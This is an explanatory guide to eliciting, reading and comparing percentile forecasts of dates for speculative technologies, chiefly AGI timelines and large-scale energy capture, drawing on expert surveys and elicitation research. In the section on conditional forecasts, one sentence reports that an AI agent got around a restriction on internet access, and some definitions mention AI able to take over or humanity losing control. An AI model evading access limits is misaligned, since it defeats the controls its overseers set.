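# Percentile forecasts for speculative technologies: how to elicit, read and compare them

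## What a percentile forecast of a date says

A percentile forecast is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event has a stated probability of having happened. People who forecast events without precedent, such as the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence or of an energy industry on the scale of the solar system, often give three years, for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports in full an early survey of such forecasts for AI, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median years for those three probabilities were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

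The event was "high-level machine intelligence", a term Müller and Bostrom coined for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For each probability, they picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never". Of 549 people invited, 170 replied, 72 of them from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The AGI group, which is committed to the idea, had a median 50% year of 2040, against 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups. Müller and Bostrom took the median of each question separately, so the triple 2022, 2040, 2075 may not match any one respondent's answers.

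The first of those years has passed, and no machine in 2022 met the definition. This does not refute the forecast, because anyone who gave 2022 as the 10% year thought there was a 90% chance that the year would end without the event. But for a single person who believed all three numbers and has learned nothing else since, the chance of arrival by 2040 fell from 50% to (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 44%.

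### Probability without a track record

Nobody can arrive at a 10% probability for such a machine by counting how often it has appeared before. The European Food Safety Authority describes two views of probability in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*. Frequentists reserve probability for things that vary, such as a field's yield from year to year, and do not apply it to lack of knowledge. Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's own statement of uncertainty, and any well-defined question can have one. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces this idea of probability as a personal degree of belief to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Shared comparisons give the numbers their meaning. Someone who says 50% considers the event as likely as heads on the toss of a fair coin, and someone who says 10% considers it as likely as drawing the one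 red ball from a bag of ten.

On the subjective view, a probability distribution describes a person's uncertainty, so there is no distribution out in the world to be ignorant of. The paper *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, which deals with expert judgment of ice sheets and sea-level rise, gives this answer to the common objection that we "don't know the probability distribution" for really new events. Risk analysts have put such uncertainty into numbers for over fifty years in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, where data are always scarce. The answer seems right, but it shows only that a forecaster can state a number, not that the number is any good.

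How much weaker depends on how speculative the event is. The date of the next hurricane to reach Florida is uncertain, but there are long records of past hurricanes, everybody agrees on what a hurricane is, and the forecaster will soon learn whether the forecast was right. Forecasts of AGI have none of these advantages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, calls AGI unprecedented and notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to learn from. People also dispute the definition of AGI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

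The event may also never happen. In the 2012–13 survey, 28 people ticked "never" for the 90% question, which means they saw more than a 10% chance that no such machine would exist by any date on offer. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, so their 90% figures are skewed early. And the forecaster may not live to see the date. The survey's highly cited AI authors were older than the average academic in 2013, and their median 90% year was 2070, when few of them can expect to be alive.

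### The cumulative curve and its percentiles

Suppose a forecaster writes a year on each of ten tickets, choosing the years so that she thinks each ticket is equally likely to carry the right date. Her tickets read 2030, 2032, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2041, 2048, 2060, 2085 and 2150. The share of tickets dated in or before a given year is her probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. Plotted for every year, these probabilities form her cumulative curve.

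| By the end of | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 | 2041 | 2048 | 2060 | 2085 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

If T is the unknown date, the curve is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041.

A percentile of the forecast is the first year by the end of which the curve reaches a given probability. The 10th percentile, or 10% year, is 2030 here, and the 50th percentile, or median, is 2037. When O'Hagan asks experts for a median, he avoids percentages and asks for the value that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. The 90th percentile is 2085, which leaves a 10% chance that the event happens later or never happens.

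Eight of the ten tickets fall between the end of 2030 and the end of 2085. This is her 80% range, the period she thinks 80% likely to contain the date. People tend to make such ranges too narrow, so the real chance may be lower. The range is lopsided, with 7 years from the 10% year to the median and 48 years from the median to the 90% year.

### Why the 50% year is neither the most likely year nor the average

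The most likely single year, or mode, is 2032, because it appears on two tickets. Yet she gives the event only a 30% chance of happening by the end of that year. The mean of the ten dates is 2055, later than seven of her ten tickets. If she changes the last ticket from 2150 to 2950, the mean rises to 2135 while the median stays at 2037. If she changes it to "never", there is no mean, but the median is still 2037. This is the main reason to ask for percentiles of a date rather than an average.

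In most such timelines, the mode comes before the median and the median before the mean, because the technology can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive arbitrarily late. Answers to the 2012–13 survey were skewed in the same way. For the 50% question, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years. These figures summarize many people's answers rather than one person's curve, but distant dates pull the mean later in both cases.

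Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, once held a forecast with this shape. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in March 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. It forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Kokotajlo no longer holds this forecast, but it still shows how far a mode can be from a median. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote in November 2026, puts 35% to 65% on a very similar event before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much.

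Mixing up the mode and the median has caused confusion. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, but the *AI 2027* scenario kept its date because 2027 was still his mode, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. By January 2026 his median for AGI was the end of 2030. Several newspapers then reported that the forecast had slipped, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their errors. The Washington Post, for one, compared the old mode with the new median. The median had moved later by two years or more, but measuring from 2027 adds another year of delay that comes only from switching statistics.

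### Why the 10% year is not a best case

The 10% year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10% chance of having happened, not the earliest date on which it could come. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away, which puts his 10% year at about 2029. When he spoke to Robert Wiblin in August 2026, he still would not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought it less likely.

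Calling a 10% year the "best case" can also mislead, because in project planning a best case means that every step goes well. A 10% year takes into account every way the event might come early, including a reckless race or a lucky accident, each weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. A detailed fast scenario describes only one of these ways, though its author can say roughly where it falls on the curve. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which corresponds roughly to the 20% year, and added that things might go even faster.

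Early arrival is not necessarily good. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave, on average, a 31% chance that the long-run impact on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Someone who shares that worry would read the 10% year more as a warning than as an optimistic estimate.

### Why ask for three numbers

People who hear only a median assume far too narrow a spread. In the Forethought essay, Ord guesses that almost anyone who heard "4 years" as a summary of Kokotajlo's curve would take it to mean between three and five years, but the curve gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away.

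This matters because many decisions do not depend on the median. Take two forecasters who both give 2038 as the 50% year. The first has numbers like Ord's, with a 10% year of 2029. The second gives 2034 as the 10% year and, when pressed, puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 1%. Suppose a government can buy an emergency plan now for 1 billion. The plan would avert a loss of 50 billion if the event came by the end of 2029, but would be worthless after that because a better plan will have replaced it. Buying makes sense if the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is above 1/50, or 2%.

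The plan is worth 10% of 50 billion, or 5 billion, under the first forecaster's probabilities, so the government should buy it. It is worth only half a billion under the second's, so the government should not. The two forecasters have the same median, so asking only for medians would have missed this difference.

The 90% year is similarly useful for planning slow projects. Founding a research field or training a generation of specialists helps only if the event comes late enough, and Forethought's essay *broad timelines* argues that people who plan around one early date will neglect such work. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader agreed that the curve should be wide but still thought most people should work on the early dates. The reader's two views are consistent, because the percentiles give only the probability of an early or late arrival, and a planner also needs to know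 how much good the work would do in each case.

### Resource capture and its two senses

Some forecasts concern resource capture, which means energy, matter or output coming under the use or control of AI systems or AI-run industry. The term covers both how much is harnessed and who controls it, and these can change separately. The amount might be measured in watts of power, tonnes of material, or the share of the Sun's output that machines collect. The *AI 2027* scenario, as Astral Codex Ten summarised it, has humanity start to colonise space around 2030, which is a claim about reach and amount. AI-run factories could multiply the world's energy use many times over while people own them and can switch them off, and AI systems could also take control of an economy no larger than today's. Ord's definition of transformative AI combines the ability to take over with the doubled rate of progress.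 A reader in the *broad timelines* discussion objected that these could be quite distinct events, with the ability to take over perhaps coming years after the faster progress, and that a careful forecaster would need a separate but related probability distribution for each. Forecasts of resource capture need the same separation, because readers can't infer the 10% year for people losing control of energy use from the 10% year for a hundredfold rise in it alone.

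## Defining the event and the conditions

Two people who give different dates may have different events in mind, so the event has to be defined before anyone gives a year. The same name can refer to different events. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, "high-level machine intelligence" only had to match a typical human in most professions. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2040 in the first survey and 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but because the definitions differ, those dates don't show whether opinion changed in between.

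Anyone who writes such a question has to decide:

- How much is enough: most jobs, 90% of them, or all?
- What would someone count or measure to find out?
- Who decides whether the event has happened?
- Must somebody have done the thing, or is it enough that somebody could?
- Does physical work count?
- What should forecasters assume about government policy, wars and other catastrophes?

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to different definitions. Some people forecast a technical capability, others its deployment, and others the transformation of society that might follow. But they also find that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so a careful definition will clarify what forecasters disagree about without making them agree.

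The choice of judge may not seem important until the event is close. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Each respondent had to decide how wide "a wide range" is, so they may have disagreed partly about what the definition meant. A month earlier Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had hinted that the company's new model Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports. A developer has a large financial stake in whether AGI is judged to have arrived, so the question should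 name someone else as the judge.

### Every task or every occupation

The best evidence of how much wording matters comes from AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All 2,778 respondents had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. For each milestone, half of the respondents named years for three fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for three fixed years. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves for each milestone and took the median from the average.

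One question, with 1,714 answers, was about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another, with 774 answers, was about the full automation of labour, meaning that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both cases, respondents were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

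The median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The 10% years were 2027 and 2037.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. A forecaster who accepts this should date the automation of all occupations no later than that of all tasks, or only slightly later if a job is more than the sum of its tasks. Yet the forecasts put occupations 69 years later, and AI Impacts has found a gap of more than fifty years in every round of the survey.

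| Year of the answers | Median, every task | Median, every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They write that if the two questions describe the same event, the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the wording alone changed the answers. They point to two differences besides the definitions.

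Only the people who dated the tasks had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Those who dated the occupations could allow for a war or a collapse of research, which would push their dates later. But this difference can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. On a straight line from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, the curve for tasks reaches about 30% in 2037, when the curve for occupations is only at 10%. For disruption alone to bring 30% down to 10%, respondents would have to think there was at least a two-in-three chance of a major disruption to science by 2037, which is hard to believe.

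The other difference is that before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and for one they had to think of themselves that would be among the last to be automated. This probably matters more, because full automation can come no earlier than the automation of the hardest occupation. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten difficult occupations a 93% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are automatable by then is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. Real occupations aren't independent, since one advance can make several automatable at once, so the true figure would be higher, but it can never exceed the chance for the hardest occupation. People who estimate a date for "every task" without this preparation may picture ordinary tasks and forget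 the hardest ones.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, also suggests that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". It further suggests that they may have taken full automation to mean that employers actually use the machines, despite the instruction.

The preprint's data count somewhat against the first suggestion. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last, the most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Construction and repair did not make the top five. AI researchers may just find it easiest to see what is hard about their own jobs, but these answers don't suggest that most of them saw robotics as the obstacle.

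The second suggestion is easier to believe because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake. They say the full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but AI Impacts told its respondents the opposite. Their report has a whole chapter on definitions, so someone halfway through a long questionnaire could also make this mistake.

AI Impacts has updated its 2023 survey with a fourth round, announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median date for AI being able to do every task moved five years earlier, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. These forecasts were already old when the results came out in September 2026, because respondents had answered in December 2024. About 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably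 underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

### Possible or done, and with or without hands

Forecasters who are asked when a technology will be feasible can focus on the technology itself. If they are asked when it will be adopted, they must also consider regulation, prices, customers who would rather deal with a person, and anything else that affects whether people use it. Adoption is easier to check because payrolls and sales figures provide evidence of it, whereas nobody can look up the year in which a machine could first have replaced every surgeon.

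Feasibility can be made more concrete. For the narrower tasks in its survey, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts called a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) instead defines a milestone, the Automated Coder, by a choice between two options. An AI company has reached it when it would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is still hypothetical, but the company's managers could answer honestly, and an outsider could look for signs of the answer in whom they hire.

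A forecast date can also depend on whether the event includes physical work. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey that defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The criterion was again feasibility, with machines able to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Tying the definition to 2025 usefully keeps it fixed as new kinds of jobs appear, and the 90% threshold means forecasters don't have to predict when the hardest occupations will be automated.

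Even with the 90% threshold, respondents cannot ignore robots. One respondent thought more than 10% of roles are manual or need a human-like body, such as those of builders, barbers and restaurant servers. If so, software alone cannot meet the definition. Several respondents said physical work had pushed their dates later, and one put the difference at one to three years, expecting robots to be the limiting factor.

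That is much smaller than the gap between AI Impacts' two questions, and it comes from a few comments rather than an experiment. These respondents also expected AGI fairly soon, which leaves less time for robotics to lag behind. Someone who thinks robotics is decades behind software would expect a far larger difference. Even the smaller difference makes a comparison with Kokotajlo's AGI milestone unreliable. His milestone requires matching top experts at cognitive work, which is a higher cognitive standard but involves no physical work, so either event could come first.

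### Forecasts that hold only on a condition

Every forecast also depends on what people choose to do about AI. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. The AI Futures Project's 2026 dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. So Kokotajlo's "mid 2028" means a 50% chance by then if nobody deliberately slows development, and it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to do so.

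A planner usually needs the chance with no condition attached, and can work it out as follows:

P(event by 2028) = P(no slowdown) × P(event by 2028 if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event by 2028 if slowdown)

Suppose a planner accepts the 50% chance of the event by mid 2028 if there is no serious slowdown, but sees a 40% chance of a slowdown, which would lower the event's chance to 20%. The overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. The planner's median is therefore later than mid 2028, even though the planner agrees with Kokotajlo about the technology.

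In 2026 the condition began to matter in practice. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access. Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing down, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, publicly called for slower development. The same article cites Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, who wrote that safety is becoming a more direct constraint on developing the most advanced models.

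The pauses make it less likely that the condition will hold until the event, so a planner should now expect a wider gap between the conditional date and the real one. They do not show that the AI Futures Project's dates were wrong. A two-week pause at one company hardly matters to a median two years away, and competitors can keep working, though a long pause across the industry would matter a great deal.

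Such conditions also make forecasts harder to check. If 2028 ends without an Automated Coder and companies have held back training for a year, nobody can judge the forecast right or wrong. If they have held it back for only three weeks, critics of the forecast will call it a miss and defenders may blame the pause. To avoid this argument, the forecaster has to say in advance how much slowing, by whom and for how long, would break the condition.

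The condition that nobody slows down AI development is also ambiguous. It could mean "When would it happen if nobody were allowed to slow down?" or "When will it happen in those futures where nobody does?" The second question could have the later answer. Companies tend to pause when their models alarm them, and the most alarming models tend to be the most capable, so the futures without a slowdown may include many in which AI turned out to be disappointing. "As fast as is technically feasible" fits the first reading better. The wording should make clear which question the forecaster is to answer.

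The conditions should also specify which catastrophes they exclude. AI Impacts' assumption of no "major negative disruption" to science presumably excludes a nuclear war, but it is unclear whether it excludes a disaster that AI itself causes before the milestone is reached. The safest course is to ask first for an unconditional forecast, then for one under a single, precisely defined condition, since the difference between the two is also useful. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts that show how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, because decision-makers can learn little from a date alone about the effects of their choices.

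### Rewriting a vague question

The question "When will AI build a Dyson sphere?" has nearly all of these problems. A Dyson sphere is a structure that gathers much of the Sun's energy output, usually imagined as a swarm of separate collectors around the Sun.

The question first needs a threshold, because "much of the Sun's output" could mean 1% or 90%, and a forecaster may picture either a complete swarm or the first few collectors. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. One percent of that is 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, roughly 200 billion times the power the world uses today. The choice of 1% is arbitrary, but the question needs a specific figure because the threshold affects the date. Going from 1% to 50% takes between five and six more doublings, which adds less than six years if the collectors' capacity doubles every year, but more than fifty if it doubles every decade. With the 1% threshold,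 the question becomes "When will AI build something that collects 1% of the Sun's output?"

"Collects" is still vague, because a cloud of dust also intercepts sunlight and a swarm might waste most of what it catches. Usable power is a better measure, averaged over a calendar year so that a brief test does not count. This wording also requires the swarm to exist, not merely to be possible. When people could start building a swarm is a separate question, and the forecast date for it should be earlier.

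"AI build" could mean that AI systems designed the collectors, that robots assembled them, or that AI decided to build them without consulting anyone. All three concern control rather than amount, so AI should be moved from the main question to a separate one.

Choosing a judge is difficult because the event may come long after everyone involved in the forecast has died. The forecaster can instead imagine an engineer with access to all the records and instruments of the time. This engineer would have plenty of evidence, since collectors on this scale would dim the Sun's light in some directions and give off an enormous amount of heat.

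The last choice is what to assume about policy and catastrophe. Here, assuming that no catastrophe happens would exclude some of the futures that worry people most, in which AI-run industry expands after humanity has lost control or died out. The main question should count those futures. A forecaster also needs to be able to answer "never", since a civilisation might not want so much power or might get it in some other way.

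The result is long, but two people who read it will have much the same event in mind:

> The event happens at the end of the first calendar year in which machines in space turn sunlight into usable power at an average rate of at least 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 1% of the Sun's output. It counts no matter who owns or controls the machines, and even if no people are alive. The judge is an engineer with access to all the records and instruments of the time. Your forecast should reflect the policies, wars and disasters you expect. You may answer "never".

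Two further questions go with it:

> Suppose governments and companies could not deliberately hold back AI or space industry for more than one year in total before the event. How would your answer change?

> If the event happens, how likely is it that AI systems decide how most of this power is used, with no person able to overrule them?

Before using these, it helps to try a few invented cases on two people who disagree about the subject. One case is giant mirrors that only send sunlight to warm Mars. The word "usable" leaves room for argument about whether they count, so the question might need to specify electricity. Another is fusion plants near Jupiter that produce the same power without sunlight. This wording excludes them, which is right for a question about Dyson spheres, but someone who only cares how much energy will be available to industry should delete "sunlight" and include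 power from any source.

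## Eliciting the three percentiles

Once the event is defined, most surveys do little more than ask for the 10%, 50% and 90% years and record the answers. But a forecaster's answers depend on which number she gives first, what other numbers she has just seen, and whether the question supplies the probability or the year.

A careful interviewer begins with practice questions, then asks why the event might come early, late or never. Only then does she ask for years, taking the outer two percentiles before the median. She checks the years against bets with known odds, tells the forecaster what his answers imply, lets him revise them and writes down his reasons. The interview need not take long. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016), putting two questions to a cancer specialist by two different methods took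 28 minutes on average.

### Anchoring

Anchoring happens when a number already in someone's mind pulls her next estimate toward it. O'Hagan describes an experiment on this in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. He told people on his training courses that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given an answer other than "Christian" to the 2011 census question on religion. He then asked how likely it was that more than 8 million of them were Muslims, and how likely that more than 2 million were. Each person saw the two questions in random order and could not go back.

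About 90 people answered each version. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on average for both questions, and the same happened in each of the ten courses, apart from a single reversal. O'Hagan admits that they were not a random sample of any population, but a result this consistent is hard to attribute to luck.

Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, give two explanations for anchoring. People may start at the anchor and adjust only until they reach a value that seems possible, so they stop at the edge of their plausible range nearest the anchor. Or the anchor may determine which evidence comes to mind. On the second account, someone asked about AGI by 2030 would think first of recent progress, while someone asked about 2100 would think first of wars and dead ends. Even irrelevant numbers have this effect, experts are susceptible to it, and warning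 people about it does not help. The interviewer's best defence is to avoid showing or mentioning any year before the forecaster names one, which rules out published medians, examples such as "2040" and on-screen sliders preset to a date.

The forecaster's own median could be an anchor too. If she gives it first and works outwards, she may stop too soon and give too narrow a range. The evidence is mixed. Welsh and Begg cite two studies in which this seems to have happened and three in which it did not. Asking for the outer years first is still worth doing, because it takes no extra effort.

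### From practice to a first set of years

People who understand their subject can still misunderstand the question. When the European Food Safety Authority first ran a survey of this kind by email, the experts' answers showed that they had not read or had not followed the instructions. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, had to discard the answers of 12 AI researchers because their numbers did not rise from one question to the next, as points on a cumulative curve must. A practice question catches such mistakes. It should be about a date that somebody can look up, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. The forecaster gives her 10%, 50% and 90% years and then learns that the answer is 1869. Her answers show whether she knows that the 10% year has to be the earliest of the three, though one question can't show whether she is well calibrated.

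Next, the forecaster sets out her reasons. People give too much weight to evidence that comes to mind easily, which tends to be recent or from their own work. In O'Hagan's workshops, the organisers collect the main evidence in a dossier, which the experts can add to beforehand and consult throughout. For a single interview, it may be enough to ask how the event could happen soon, what could delay it for a very long time and why it might never happen. The forecaster should answer all three before she gives a year, because someone who has already said "2040" will tend to look for reasons to defend it.

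Forecasters need to give a separate probability for "never". In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would first experience the world from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The researchers' median probability for "never" was 10%, and the mean was 29%. Anyone who puts more than 10% on "never" has no 90% year, because their cumulative probability stays below 90%. Yet the researchers who were asked for a 90% year could not choose "never", and their median answer was 2100. If the interviewer asks for the probability of "never" first, a forecaster who says 20% can leave the 90% year blank and give a 75% year instead.

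For the outer years, O'Hagan advises starting with limits that the forecaster would be very surprised to see broken. To test a limit, the interviewer asks her to imagine a report that the truth lies just outside it. If she would believe the report rather than assume it was mistaken, she should move the limit outwards. She then works inwards from the limits to the year by which she sees a 10% chance of arrival, and to the year after which she sees a 10% chance that the event is still to come or never will. Welsh and Begg recommend this direction because people stop as soon as they reach values they are unsure about, and so would leave those years out of the range if they worked outwards from a best guess. They also cite evidence that people do better when asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles separately than when asked for an 80% range.

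O'Hagan does not trust percentiles far from the middle. He asked people on one course how long a taxi driver should allow for a drive to Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure would be enough, and others a time they were "almost sure" would be enough. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, so they seem to have treated "95%" as another way of saying "very likely". This was one small class, and 10% and 90% are less extreme than 95%, but the result is still a good reason to check a 10% year before accepting it.

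Forecasters may also give narrow ranges on purpose, because a wide one feels uninformative. Someone who believes the event could come in 2030 or 2150 may be embarrassed to say so, and the interviewer should tell her that this answer is acceptable.

The expert gives the median last. This is the year for which she thinks the technology is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. Asking for the most likely year instead is a mistake, because it usually comes well before the median. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, suggests asking for the most likely value to avoid confusion, but thatwording suits quantities whose range is symmetrical, where it does little harm.

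### Bets, implied probabilities and revision

Suppose a forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% years are 2030, 2040 and 2090, with a 5% chance of "never". To check the 10% year, the interviewer asks her to imagine a sealed envelope that contains the true date, or the word "never". She can win £100 today if the envelope shows a date up to the end of 2030, or if she draws the one red ball from a bag of ten, and she must choose between the two bets. If she prefers the envelope, she must think the chance of arrival by 2030 is more than 10%, so her 10% year should be earlier. If she prefers the bag, it should be later. The interviewer changes the year until she has no preference. For the median, a coin toss replaces the draw from the bag. For the 90% year, she chooses between a bet on "after 2090 or never" and the red ball.

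The envelope matters because a real bet on AGI might pay out after the forecaster's death or in a world where money is worth little. Her choice would then depend on more than her probabilities.

She can also compare the lowest and highest percentiles. Under her forecast, the technology is just as likely to arrive by 2030 as it is to arrive after 2090 or never. If she would much rather bet on one of these outcomes than the other, at least one of the two years is wrong.

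Bets do little to widen a range that is too narrow. Welsh and Begg cite an experiment in which betting, and imagining values outside the range, changed its width only slightly, though the bets did improve people's best estimates. Bets are more useful for checking whether the forecaster meant what she said.

Feedback does this too, by showing her implications of her years that she may not have noticed. She has put 40% on the ten years from 2031 to 2040 and another 40% on the fifty years after that. If the event has not happened by the end of 2030, the chance that it happens by the end of 2040 is 44%, calculated as for the 2012–13 survey. If it has not happened by the end of 2040, and she spreads the later 40% evenly, the chance that it happens in the 2040s is 8/50, or 16%.

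She may well mean this, since AI that still falls short in 2040 might have run into an obstacle that nobody knows how to remove. Or she may realise that she said 2090 only because it sounded safely distant. If she brings the 90% year forward to 2070, the chance for the 2040s rises to about 27%. The interviewer should ask only whether she believes the result, without suggesting which answer is better.

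The written record should contain the exact wording of the question, the forecaster's first and revised answers, the reasons for each change, and any evidence that would have changed the forecaster's mind. Without the reasons, nobody can tell a year later whether a new median reflects new evidence or a different mood.

### Bisection, chips and the four-step interval

Bisection elicits percentiles without asking the forecaster for percentages. After setting the outer limits, she names the year that the technology is equally likely to arrive before or after, then splits the periods on either side in the same way. Dstl suggests asking where she would put the dividing line so that she would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side. If her median is 2040 and she splits the earlier period at 2034, her 25% year is 2034. Splitting the period before 2034 gives a 12.5% year, close to the 10% year.

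The interviewer never supplies a number, so the expert has no anchors except her own. O'Hagan expects the two outer limits to pull the median in opposite directions and roughly cancel out. For dates that seems optimistic, because the late limit may be centuries away and the early one only a year or two. Every later split also depends on the median, so an error there spreads to all the other years. Some people find the splits hard to understand. Four analysts who tried the method at Dstl, estimating the road distance between two stadiums, struggled at first with the quarter points. O'Hagan also accepts a version in which the expert divides the range into three equally likely parts.

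In the chips method, also known as trial roulette, the forecaster distributes 10 to 20 chips among bins that cover all the possible values. With 20 chips, each is worth 5%. The forecaster from the last example might place hers like this:

| Period | 2026–30 | 2031–35 | 2036–40 | 2041–50 | 2051–70 | 2071–90 | After 2090 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

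Counting chips from the left gives her three percentiles: 2 chips by 2030, 10 by 2040 and 18 by 2090. The chips also show that she gives the 2040s 15%, almost twice what an even spread from 2041 to 2090 would give them. "Never" has its own bin, so she can't overlook it.

The method's main benefit is that it makes the forecaster consider every period. In three experiments, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010, *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*) asked people to give a probability for each of a set of intervals covering every possible outcome, and this significantly reduced their tendency to be too precise.

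Part of that improvement may come from a different bias. People tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see, so the choice of bins affects the answer. O'Hagan asked one class how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. People who saw a single bin for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw it split into two bins gave the two a total of 10.4%. The class was small, but the bias is an obvious danger when forecasting dates. An interviewer who offers ten bins before 2040 and one bin for everything later will probably get an early forecast. People may also arrange the chips into a pleasing shape, which is one reason O'Hagan prefers splitting into halves or thirds.

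Grigore and colleagues compared chips with a method that first asks for the lowest, highest and most likely values, then builds four intervals from them and asks for the probability of each. Six clinicians completed both in random order, with unrelated questions in between to make them forget their first answers. They found the chips easier but thought the interval method captured their beliefs slightly better, and one said it prompted more careful thought. The sample is too small to establish which method is better, but the responses suggest that people don't always trust the easiest method most.

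With the four-step interval, the expert doesn't have to produce a range for a preset probability. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a version in which the expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then rates how confident she is that the interval contains the truth. People are better at judging a range than at producing one for a given probability, and the format gave less overconfident ranges than earlier studies had found. It suits anyone who, like the people in O'Hagan's taxi exercise, treats a stated percentage as another way of saying "very likely".

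A date range with a confidence level does not give the three percentiles directly. If the forecaster says 2030 to 2070 with 60% confidence, the other 40% could lie before 2030, after 2070 or on "never", so the interviewer has to ask how she would divide it. If she puts 10% before 2030 and 30% on after 2070 or never, 2030 is her 10% year and 2070 is her 70% year. The interviewer still needs another question or a fitted curve to get the 90% year.

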